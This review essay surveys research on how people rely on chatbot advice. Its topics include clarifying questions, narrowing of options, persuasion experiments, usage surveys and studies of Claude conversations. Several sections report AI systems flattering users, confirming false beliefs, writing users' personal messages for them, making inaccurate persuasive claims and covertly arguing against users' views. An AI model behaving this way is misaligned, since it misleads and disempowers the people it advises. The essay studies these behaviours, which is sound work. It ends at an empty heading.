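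A system that abstained on its doubtful answers would be more useful than one that abstained at random, but it would still leave some people worse off than hedging would. In the earlier example of an AI that hedges on its doubtful answers, Ada would lose nothing if it withheld them, because she already does better by ignoring them. Someone who does worse than the AI on those questions would lose out, because they could no longer follow its answers.

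### Clarifying questions

A gentler way to leave the choice with the user is to ask what they want before recommending anything, as chatbots now do more often. A model that knows what matters to a person can give advice that fits, but Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, found that the questions also make people less careful with the answer.

The 180 participants each worked through three everyday decisions, such as renting a flat or buying a car. Each decision had three firm requirements, such as installation within a week for a smart lock. Half the participants got an answer straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they would rather fit the lock themselves or have somebody do it, and then got an answer that followed those preferences. Each participant got one answer that met all the requirements and two that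 each broke one. They could accept an answer as it stood or ask for changes.

Those who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but their general trust in the AI was no higher. They spent less time reviewing the answers, asked for fewer changes, and accepted more answers unchanged, including ones that broke a requirement.

People were also more likely to accept a mistake if it concerned something the AI had asked about. When the assistant asked who should install the lock and then recommended the right kind of installer two weeks too late, fewer people objected than when the mistake was in a part of the plan it hadn't asked about. Being asked about the installation apparently made them feel that it was taken care of. Similarly, if a chatbot asks the woman with the job offer how often she wants to visit her father and then proposes a schedule with exactly that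 many visits, she may not notice that the new employer doesn't allow the days off.

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. An answer that fits a person's preferences needs fewer changes, and the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal answer. But a better fit doesn't justify accepting broken requirements, which participants could have found by rereading the instructions. Such mistakes are easy to miss even when the model doesn't ask questions. In a pilot study, only 6 of 21 people spotted a broken requirement, and only one spotted a factual error. In the main study, 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compare options and check details when they use AI.

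### Deciding first and seeing several views

Zheng and colleagues summarise earlier research in which designs that made people deliberate reduced over-reliance, and questions that prompted users to reason about an answer helped them spot flawed claims. Users rated the deliberation designs worse. People liked clarifying questions about their preferences, but those questions made them less watchful. This is a problem for a company that trains its models on users' approval.

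The simplest such design requires people to commit to a decision before they see the advice. Judge-advisor experiments nearly always do this to measure the advice's influence, so they seldom have a comparison group that saw the advice first. The trial by Everett and colleagues did vary the order, and physicians improved whether they saw the advice before or after committing. Committing first doesn't fully prevent over-reliance. The dermatologists studied by Chanda and colleagues had all written down an answer first, but still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the AI disagreed.

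Unlike a printed recommendation, a chatbot's advice can be influenced by the user's own view, because people tend to tell it what they have decided. In the thirty-task experiment, participants stated their leaning first, and the suggested opening message passed it on to the chatbot, which then favoured arguments on that side. Someone who wants an independent check on a decision would do better to write it down and not share it until the model has answered.

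The evidence that presenting several views corrects one-sided advice is indirect. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, critical replies included the other person's perspective more often, but they also included the judgment that the user had behaved badly, and either could have changed users' minds. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people moved further from their leanings when the chatbot raised more opposing arguments. Villavicencio and colleagues added diagrams of arguments for and against to medical answers, but the diagrams did not improve accuracy, and people who saw them checked fewer sources. A second view probably helps when it contains something the person hadn't considered, but does little when it only makes the answer look thorough.

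### When people need a clear answer

One objection to all these designs is that they fail people who need to be told what to do. A person with chest pain needs an instruction to call an ambulance, and a balanced discussion of the options could be fatal. The *Model Spec* partly reflects this concern, since one of its principles for ChatGPT is that people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. The people who felt least able to decide alone also responded worst to abstention.

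Users seem to want answers most for questions that have a right answer. When Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants which tasks they would rather discuss with the chatbot, they chose complex tasks and tasks with a right answer more often, and moral ones less often. Leaving out the answer can backfire in such tasks. In Bo, Wan and Anderson's experiment with jars of beans, people rejected far more good advice when the answer was left out. OpenAI has also moved towards directness. In its notes on a March 2026 update to ChatGPT, it says the update reduces "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" because these interrupt the conversation.

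Cheng and colleagues tried out neutral replies to moral questions for their experiments and found that people often read them as approval. Someone who describes lying to a partner and gets an even-handed list of considerations may conclude that the lie was acceptable. To avoid giving that impression, a model may have to say that it doesn't endorse the lie.

However, a clear answer can do harm if it is wrong. In the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, a chatbot that argued for the worse provider left many people worse off than no advice would have. A firm verdict on a quarrel carries a similar risk, because the model has only one side's account, which may be incomplete. The critical model made people more willing to apologise, which is good if they had behaved badly but could harm someone whose partner routinely blames them for everything. The experiment did not record how many participants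 owed anyone an apology.

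## Whether AI advice narrows the options people consider

A clear answer, even a good one, can stop a person from looking for alternatives. The official may get sound arguments for keeping the bus route and for cutting it, and still never think of running a smaller bus on request. Persuasive advice may often have this effect, but few experiments have measured it, and the closest ones mostly concern shopping and entertainment.

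### Narrowing, sameness and persuasion

People who worry about narrowing may mean any of three effects. An official who asks a chatbot for advice may consider fewer options than he would have without it. Officials in many towns may end up considering the same options. Or the chatbot may persuade an official of one option, such as cutting a route.

Each can happen without the others. If a chatbot gives fifty officials the same list of six options, each official may consider more than before while the fifty towns together consider fewer. An official who studies all six and is then persuaded to cut the route hasn't narrowed his search at all. The three effects therefore need different measures:

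| Effect | What to record | Whom to compare |
|---|---|---|
| One person considers fewer options | The options each person lists or inspects before deciding, and how much they differ | People with and without AI |
| Many people consider the same options | How far different people's lists overlap | Groups with and without a shared model |
| One option gains support | Support for that option before and after the advice | People who did and did not hear the case for it |

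Researchers measure the variety of options as well as their number, because a simple count can include near-duplicates, such as cutting a route in March and cutting it in April.

AI advice could narrow the options people consider in several ways. A single recommendation gives the user nothing to compare it with. A long list may do little better if people look only at the top. A model may also tend to suggest the same options to everyone who asks a similar question. A persuasive argument may make further searching seem pointless.

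People who switch to a different model may still get the same defaults. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) gave models a task with no correct answer and compared what they picked out with what people had marked while reading. The models agreed with one another more than with the people. But models don't agree on everything. The four models that divided Spain's social budget differed widely on pensions.

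### Why sameness matters for groups

Suppose there are ten ways to deal with the bus route, and each of five advisers independently considers three of them at random. Each adviser has a 70 per cent chance of missing any given option, so

chance that at least one adviser considers it = 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

If all five advisers take the same three options from one model, the chance is only 0.30. Each considers three options in both cases, so a study that counted options per person would find no narrowing.

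A model can help every adviser and still harm the group. Suppose one of the ten options is the best, and the model's three suggestions include it 60 per cent of the time. Each adviser's chance of considering the best option doubles from 30 to 60 per cent, but the group's chance falls from 83 to 60 per cent because all the advisers consider the same three options. The group gains only if the model includes the best option more than 83 per cent of the time.

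A little independent thought recovers much of the loss. If each adviser takes the model's three options and adds one at random from the other seven, the chance that somebody considers a given option is

0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − (6/7)⁵) = 0.68

Even without AI, real advisers are less independent than this calculation assumes, because they have similar training and read the same reports. The true loss from sharing a model is therefore probably smaller. The calculation also assumes that an adviser who thinks of the best option mentions it and that the others recognise its merits.

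### How many options an assistant should show

Castro and colleagues showed theoretically that when an AI assistant has incomplete information about what a user wants, a single recommendation can be badly wrong for people with unusual preferences. Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026) later argued in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* that offering several recommendations reduces this problem, and they calculated how many are worth showing.

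In their model, a product has d features, and its value to the user depends on how closely these match the user's tastes. The user describes those tastes imprecisely, the assistant replies with n recommendations, and the user picks the best one. The aim is to maximise

value of the best recommendation − λc × information in the description − λs × log n

Here λc is the effort of explaining what one wants, and λs is the effort of looking through the list. Search effort grows with the logarithm of n, so going from one recommendation to three adds as much effort as going from three to nine.

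An ordinary assistant might draw its recommendations at random from the products it thinks the user may want. In that case, over a range of moderate costs, the best policy is for the user to describe part of what they want and the assistant to then recommend several products. The ideal number of recommendations grows exponentially with the number of features d, as e^(αd), because the assistant has to cover combinations of whatever the user left unsaid. Three price levels and three styles already make nine. Dong and colleagues give an example with 15 features and an ideal list of 15 products, but their stated α of 0.15 gives only 9 or 10 in the formula.

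A more sophisticated assistant can also adjust how closely its recommendations follow the description. When there are many features, the best policy is then to rely almost entirely on either a precise description or a long list, whichever takes less effort.

Nobody has tested this theory on people. It assumes that users recognise the best option when they see it, which is reasonable when they are choosing headphones but less so for the woman deciding whether to move away from her father. It also leaves out Zheng and colleagues' finding that people check an answer less carefully after telling the AI what they want. It maximises the benefit to one user at a time, so it doesn't account for any value in different advisers seeing different lists.

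### Choices made by AI agents

Some people now let an AI agent choose for them. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) tested how this changes the variety of a person's choices and how much those choices differ from other people's.

The first study used records from 1,000 American Facebook users, collected between 2007 and 2012. GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages that a user already followed. A generic agent received no information about the user, while a personalised one received the user's age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. The baseline was a random pick from each pair. In the second study, 348 people chose 10 to 15 items each from catalogues of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts, and agents running on GPT-5 mini chose the same number for them. The personalised agent in this study received a summary of the person's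 ChatGPT history.

The researchers scored choices as more distinctive the less popular they were. They measured variety of topic by entropy, which shows how evenly choices are spread over k categories:

variety = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

Each p is the share of choices in one category. Twelve films spread evenly over six categories score 1, twelve dramas score 0, and seven dramas plus one film from each of the other five categories score about 0.75. A second measure captured variety in the personalities of a page's followers in the first study and in the content of the items in the second study.

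The table shows how the agents' choices differed from the comparison choices, in standard deviations:

| | Distinctiveness | Variety of topic | Second measure of variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook pages, generic agent | −0.21 | −0.21 | +0.12 |
| Facebook pages, personalised agent | −0.08 | −0.31 | −0.09 |
| Films, books and podcasts, generic agent | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Films, books and podcasts, personalised agent | +0.74 | none detectable | −0.18 |

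The generic agent favoured popular choices in both studies, very strongly in the second, but it usually widened the range of each person's choices. The personalised agent better preserved people's unusual tastes, and in the second study it chose less popular items than people chose themselves, but it tended to narrow the range of each person's choices. The paper's subtitle, that agents reduce both distinctiveness and diversity, is therefore too sweeping.

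Popularity is also an imperfect measure of sameness, because everybody would score as distinctive if an agent gave them all the same obscure documentary. Comparing people's lists directly would be a better test. The generic agent in the second study would probably do badly on it, because it had no information about individual users to base different selections on.

The personalised agent chose a narrower range when it picked items one at a time instead of all at once, and when it worked from the person's earlier choices of the same kind. Asking for a whole list at once may therefore preserve some variety. With most versions of the agent, people who chose a wide range for themselves were no more likely to get a wide range from it.

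When people delegate a decision to an AI agent instead of asking it for advice, they never consider the options themselves, so any narrowing happens inside the agent, where it is hard to see. In tests reported in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), most models acting as shopping agents contacted only a few businesses even when they had many to choose from, and they tended to accept early offers. In one set of tests, starting agents with 100 search results instead of three reduced the value consumers got by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. A user might easily believe that the agent had compared all 100.

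### Searching by conversation

The questions people ask can also narrow their search. *Generative echo chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) tested this by having people research essays on controversial questions, such as whether the federal government should fund "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with American immigration enforcement. According to the summary in *ConSearcher* (2026), conversational search could make people more selective in what they read and more polarised in their opinions than web search did. A model biased towards the user's view could make this worse.

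*Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) suggests one explanation. People who prefer one side of a question used to have to choose a newspaper or website that shared their view. With a chatbot, they may get a one-sided answer because of how they phrase the question, perhaps without realising it. If the woman with the job offer asks what people gain by moving for work, an accurate answer will list only gains.

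In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) came closest to counting the options people consider. They asked 362 residents of New York and New Jersey to find an event they would like to attend among roughly 4,000 in New York City. Some used a standard page with menus and a search box, some used only a chatbot, and others had both. The researchers measured how much participants valued the event they picked by having them choose between a ticket and various sums of money. One in 20 participants received the ticket or money they chose.

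| | Menus | Chatbot only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event categories searched (of 3) | 1.87 | 1.10 | 1.62 |
| Searches for things not in the catalogue | 0.60 | 1.17 | 0.36 |
| Chose one of the first ten events shown | 49.0% | 62.8% | 52.9% |
| Minutes spent searching | 2.75 | 3.57 | 2.91 |
| Average value of the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |

People with only the chatbot mostly stayed within one category. People with menus could see that the catalogue contained music, sports, and arts and theatre, but chatbot users had to guess, and one searched for food events, which the catalogue didn't have. Chatbot users may also have been less patient with the results because they spent about 37 per cent of their time writing requests and waiting for replies, compared with 3 per cent for people with menus.

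Among people who had nothing particular in mind, those with only the chatbot valued their chosen event at about $16 less than those with menus. People looking for a particular artist or team did equally well with either. Across all participants, the difference in value between the chatbot and the menus could be due to chance, but people with only the chatbot did significantly worse than people with both.

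People who choose from the top of a list may do so because they trust its order, not because they are tired. The chatbot sorted events by how well they matched the request, while the menus sorted them by date, so people had more reason to trust the top of the chatbot's list. In the study by Matz and colleagues, the order of the catalogue hardly affected what people chose, but they could see all 150 items and had to pick at least ten.

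Allu and Kagan found no difference between an older OpenAI model and two newer ones, and concluded that companies should invest in page design rather than more capable models. But the models only wrote the replies, and the search behind them was identical. The experiment therefore can't show whether a better model would help if it could run the search itself or begin by telling users what was available.

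### Advice to add and advice to stop

Advice omits some options because neither people nor models tend to think of them. Barry and Adelina (2025) found in *People overlook subtractive solutions to mental health problems* that people advise others to start doing things far more often than to stop. In their first study, 240 Americans read descriptions of people with symptoms of depression or anxiety. For each description, they suggested an average of 2.8 things to start or do more of, and 0.9 to stop or do less of. On Reddit forums about depression and anxiety, the averages were 1.9 and 0.2.

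The imbalance shrank when the researchers explained the difference, gave examples and asked first for things to stop. It disappeared when people advised a close friend, and when all of a stranger's problems came from harmful activities such as gambling.

GPT-4o had the same bias. Researchers gave it each of 16 descriptions 50 times, and it suggested more things to start than to stop, whatever the person's problems were. The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because people in the matching study had separate boxes for things to stop and things to start, while the model got an open question. Its instructions also told it to answer as an American adult, so it may have been imitating the people whose bias the researchers were studying.

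*Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction* (Uhler, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that models have a stronger bias than people towards adding things. People and models did the same two kinds of puzzle, in which they had to make a pattern symmetrical or change a summary. Both usually added something, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o did so more than people. When removing something was the quicker solution, people added less often, but GPT-4 added more often. GPT-4o also added less often in the writing task, but efficiency made no difference to it in the pattern task.

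In the University of Bath's *Why mental health advice often adds to your to-do list* (2025), Adelina warns that chatbots "risk amplifying this bias" and suggests designing them to ask what people could give up. Nobody has yet shown that talking to a chatbot makes people think of fewer things to stop. Barry and Adelina did not test whether stopping things works better than adding them, and their participants expected it to work less well. Failing to suggest things to stop could still matter outside mental health. For example, a chatbot might suggest that the woman with the job offer add weekly calls and monthly visits to her father without asking which commitments she could drop.

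### What persuasion experiments measured

In persuasion experiments, a model argues for one position and researchers measure how far people move towards it. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. On average, people who had a persuasive conversation moved 9.4 points further towards the model's position than people who didn't. GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and more than a third of its effect remained a month later.

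Models were more persuasive when instructed to use facts and evidence (10.6 points) than when simply instructed to persuade (8.3 points). Storytelling and appeals to people's moral values were less effective. Each additional factual claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Giving the model personal information about the user added less than one point.

A correction has weakened an earlier finding that personal information mattered more. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), people debated either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents, the odds that they moved towards its side were 81 per cent higher than when the opponent was a human without such information. The paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the information than without it. But Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author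 Correction*, found a calculation error, and once corrected, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Fact-checking rated 62 per cent of the claims by one version of GPT-4o as accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people, since telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. A model that produces many claims quickly probably gets more of them wrong.

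Models also beat skilled people by giving more information. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000. The models shifted people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and wrote 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since had extra coaching.

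Message length may help explain why comparisons of models and people disagree, because a model loses its main advantage when the messages in a study are of similar length. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found almost no average difference between messages written by models and by people. But *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used live conversations and found that all four models were more persuasive than the human comparison on immigration, with an average effect of 0.203 scale points compared with 0.135.

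Changing people's opinions and getting them to act seem to require different methods. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which models asked people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, this raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The fact-heavy instructions were among the best at changing opinions but the least effective at getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. A chatbot might therefore influence the woman who is longing to get away more by prompting her to act on that wish than by changing her mind.

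People in these experiments were paid to discuss a subject the researchers had chosen. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in ordinary use with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. A single open argument moved another group's opinions by 0.36 standard deviations.

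The hidden arguments had few chances to work. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to prompt such arguments, 40 per cent of the group never saw one. If the whole effect came from the other 60 per cent, the effect among them would still be only about 0.06. This is reassuring about secret political campaigns, but less so about personal advice, because someone who asks whether to take a job has already raised the subject and wants to hear arguments.

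None of these persuasion experiments measured how many options people considered. They recorded agreement with a statement, signatures, donations, or support for a policy. The city budget experiment by Fisher and colleagues didn't measure the number of options either, and it fixed the four services in advance. After hearing 22 claims for a policy, a person may know more about it but have thought of no alternatives, or may have thought of several while looking for objections. Researchers could find out which by asking people to list their options before and after the conversation.

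### When narrowing or sameness does no harm

Even without AI, people rarely consider many options. Allu and Kagan cite research showing that consumers usually compare only a few products, and that online catalogues and recommendation tools increased purchases of niche products by making them easier to find. A chatbot could similarly make overlooked options easier to find, such as taking the bus, if asked, or working remotely for a period before a move. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the convergence in their experiment came partly from considerations that people had neglected. In the event search, people with both menus and a chatbot did at least as well as people with menus alone. The narrowing therefore came from removing the menus rather than from adding the chatbot.

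A long list of options isn't valuable in itself. An official with two workable plans is better off than an official with ten bad ones. If a question has a right answer, it is good for everybody to reach that answer.

Even then, sharing a model has a drawback, because people who make the same mistake can't correct one another. Suppose five advisers vote on a question with two possible answers. If they all follow a model that is right 80 per cent of the time, the group is right 80 per cent of the time. If they decide independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 68 per cent of the time, so the model helps. But if each is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 84 per cent of the time, so the group does better without the model, even though the model is more accurate than any single adviser.

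The best answer to the bus route question depends on the town. A small on-demand bus may suit a town where a few elderly people live far apart but fail in one where forty pupils need to reach school at the same time. If both towns take the same default from the same model, at least one will get a worse service than it could have had.

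## What conversation records, surveys and case reports show

Experiments show how people respond to advice in conditions that researchers have chosen, but not how many people ask a chatbot whether to take a job in another city, or how often the answer misleads them outside a study. Surveys, records of real conversations and reports of individual failures provide some of this missing evidence, though each has limits. Surveys depend on what people remember and admit, conversation records don't show what users do after they close the chat, and case reports cover only the failures that somebody noticed.

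### How many people ask AI for advice

In February 2026, one in ten American adults said they used chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 people. Among adults under 30, the figure was one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Medical advice was a more common use, at 20 per cent, according to ABC News, which also reports that 49 per cent of adults had used a chatbot, up from 33 per cent in 2024. ABC describes the percentages for each use as shares of chatbot users, but the table in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) gives them as shares of all adults. About two in five chatbot users must therefore have asked one for medical advice.

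In Britain, Ipsos surveyed 2,189 adults online in July 2025 for *Public opinion towards AI* (2025), and 18 per cent said they had asked AI for advice on a personal problem. Other British surveys give higher figures. Tech World BD's *One in three use AI for emotional support* (2025) describes a survey of more than 2,000 adults by the AI Security Institute, which also ran the British trial of personal advice. Enock and Margetts looked at regular users in *Large Language Models in the UK*, and the consumer organisation Which? looked at people who use AI search in their private lives.

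| Survey | Who was counted | What they used AI for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | American adults | Emotional support | 10% |
| Ipsos | British adults aged 16–75 who are online | Advice on personal problems | 18% |
| AI Security Institute, reported by Tech World BD | British adults | Emotional support or social interaction | about 33% |
| Enock and Margetts | Regular British users | Personal and emotional support | 31% |
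| Which? | British users of AI search in private life | Knowledge or advice on a subject | 55% |

The figures differ mostly because the questions and the respondents differed. "Social interaction" may include chatting to pass the time, and a survey of regular users leaves out people who rarely or never use a chatbot. The Ipsos figure is the closest estimate of the share of the public who have asked a chatbot for personal advice, but it includes people who tried it once out of curiosity. None of these figures shows whether people followed the advice.

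Questions about trust don't reveal reliance either, since people's trust in an adviser may not match whether they follow its advice. In a YouGov survey, 12 per cent of Britons said chatbots would give good relationship advice, fewer than the 18 per cent who told Ipsos they had asked AI about a personal problem. The two surveys had different samples and questions, but young Americans show a similar mismatch. They use chatbots for emotional support more than older people do, yet in June 2026 about half of adults under 30 told Pew Research Center (2026) that chatbots hurt people who use them for support with loneliness. Among all adults, 39 per cent thought chatbots did more harm than good for loneliness and 19 per cent thought the opposite, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026).

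### What people bring to chatbots

Conversation records show more directly what people ask. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) began with a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, reduced to about 639,000 by filtering for unique users. An automated classifier labelled roughly 6 per cent of these as people asking what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness made up 27 per cent of these requests, careers 26 per cent, relationships 12 per cent and money 11 per cent.

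Claude's answers were sycophantic in 9 per cent of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. The rate was 18 per cent when users pushed back and 9 per cent when they didn't, so people who test advice by arguing with it may mistake sycophancy for the correction of an error. In a later test, Anthropic had models continue real conversations in which earlier models had flattered the user. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, though Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the training examples it had written to reduce sycophancy.

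Some users asked about medicine doses, infant care, immigration or debt. Claude usually recommended human help with such questions, but a referral does little for the people who said they were using AI because they could not find or afford a professional. About 22 per cent of people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, and others may have done so without mentioning it. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from the transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom they would otherwise have asked.

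The evidence from work conversations is somewhat different. Anthropic (2026) let outside researchers design studies of its usage data, and Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab analysed roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. In more than half, people handed over a consequential task, meaning one that affects other people or is hard to undo. Yet in nearly three quarters, people set the direction while Claude assisted, and they usually adapted its output instead of using it word for word. Adapting the text is only weak evidence of care, because an official who rewrites every paragraph of a chatbot's bus report may still not check its passenger forecast.

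Public affairs come up less often. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 4.3 million conversations from three public collections and found political content in 3.9 per cent, using a broad definition that includes help with a complaint to a government agency. People mostly wanted information, drafts or help with documents, and seldom stated an opinion. The persuasion experiments, in which a chatbot argues for one side of an issue, therefore resemble only a small part of political use. A chatbot giving a slanted summary of a planning document would be closer to typical use. The collections can't show how officials use chatbots, because they don't record which users are officials.

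### Three kinds of distortion

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of harmful advice in real conversations. The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The study looked for situational disempowerment, which it defines as the extent to which people's beliefs about a situation are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose the woman with the job offer tells Claude that her sister keeps pressing her to stay near their father. Reality distortion occurs if Claude confirms, on her word alone, that the sister is manipulating her, and she comes to believe it. Value judgment distortion occurs if she lets Claude decide what a daughter owes a sick parent, and its answer displaces her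 own values. Action distortion occurs if she sends her sister an angry message that Claude wrote and that isn't what she would have wanted to say.

Under this definition, asking for advice or changing one's behaviour is not disempowering. Losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needs it to see the situation clearly or act on their values. The definition is close to over-reliance as measured by a person's own aims, but it also covers people whose existing mistake the model confirms, even if the advice did not change their view.

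To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read and grade the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For action distortion, asking "should I send this now?" is mild, regularly handing over significant decisions is moderate, and handing over many decisions in different parts of life is severe. Software then grouped summaries of similar conversations, so the researchers could study common patterns without reading individual chats.

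More than 95 per cent of Opus's grades fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because grading every conversation "mild" would come within one level of every human grade except "severe". The first filter also screened out about a tenth of the conversations that should have counted as moderate or severe on some measure. The rates below are therefore rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise.

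### How often severe cases occur

Anthropic published these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Each severe kind occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Together they could occur in about one in 700, if no conversation showed more than one kind.

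These averages include computer programming, which came up in about 40 per cent of conversations and carried almost no risk. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did around 5 per cent of those about health and about society and culture. (Anthropic's own chart shows a figure closer to 9.5 per cent for relationships.) These figures are more relevant than the overall average to someone asking about a marriage. But they include moderate cases, so comparing the 8 per cent with the one in 1,300 would exaggerate the risk of relationship advice.

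A low rate can still produce a large count. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, the rate of 0.076 per cent for severe reality distortion gives

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations a day

The same assumption gives about 48,000 conversations a day with severe value judgment distortion and 17,000 with severe action distortion. The volume is hypothetical, and another company's chatbot could have quite different rates because its model and users differ. The results are also counts of conversations rather than people, so one person who returns every evening to discuss the same imagined conspiracy could account for dozens of them.

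In the reality distortion cases, Claude rarely invented things outright. More often, it agreed with what the user already believed or gave confident answers about things it could not know, most commonly what another person was thinking. In some severe cases, it told users they were right that intelligence agencies were watching them and treated technical glitches as proof. Users usually asked for this confirmation and built on it, so their beliefs tended to grow during the conversation.

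In the value judgment cases, Claude mostly judged people's character, such as by calling a partner toxic. In the action cases, it typically wrote complete scripts. Some users asked it to write every message to a romantic interest and say how many hours to wait before sending each one. Users in the action cases rarely objected to the advice, but they did so more often than users who asked for moral verdicts.

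### Potential and actual harm

All these rates measure the potential for disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues compare this with a doctor's power over a patient. A doctor controls access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about the illness, so the potential is high, but a good doctor uses that position in the patient's interest. Similarly, a person who asks Claude to write every difficult email may get emails that say exactly what the person means. A transcript seldom contains enough about someone's values to show whether they were actually disempowered.

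The researchers therefore looked separately for signs of actual harm, such as regret or actions based on a false belief. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048 per cent of the 1.5 million conversations (about 720) and of actual action distortion in 0.018 per cent (about 270). They found no actual value judgment distortion in this sample, though a person who has adopted somebody else's values may not notice.

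In the action cases, people had sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that Claude wrote or coached them to write. Some regretted it immediately and said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". People who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators.

Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably a lower bound, because people who regret following advice may not go back and tell the chatbot. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but false alarms could inflate the figures. Opus checked for signs of actual harm only in conversations it had already graded moderate or severe, of which there were between 13,000 and 28,000, based on the published counts. If it wrongly flagged an adopted false belief in 3 to 5 per cent of them, those errors alone could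 produce the 720.

About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Harm was more common when users were in distress, were emotionally attached to Claude, depended on it, or treated it as an authority. These links are plausible, but the same model graded both the user's condition and the harm from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation may have scored high on both.

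### Good ratings and a rising trend

Users can rate a Claude conversation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which shares it with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues graded more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. In the quarrel experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people also rated a model higher when it took their side.

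Ratings fell below average where the transcript showed actual distortion of people's value judgments or actions. The grader often counted these cases because the person expressed regret, so the low ratings don't establish that people generally come to dislike advice they have acted on. Conversations where people adopted false beliefs kept above-average ratings, which fits the finding that most of these people saw nothing wrong.

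High ratings would matter most if companies trained models to earn them. The researchers tested Anthropic's preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer and helps train a chatbot. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick among them. Picking from more answers didn't reduce the share of disempowering picks or raise it much, so in this test the preference model didn't discourage such answers or strongly reward them.

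The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had come out shortly before, but a new model alone would not explain a rise that took several months. The rate also rose within riskier subjects, so a shift toward those subjects would not alone explain the increase either.

Part of the rise may come from a change in which conversations people rate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering, or 2 per cent. If models improve and users send 400 fewer complaints about broken code and other failures, the same 20 make up 3.3 per cent of the remaining 600. People may also have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations, so the trend is not evidence that Claude's advice got worse, though it is a reason to keep measuring.

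### Whether users check or challenge answers

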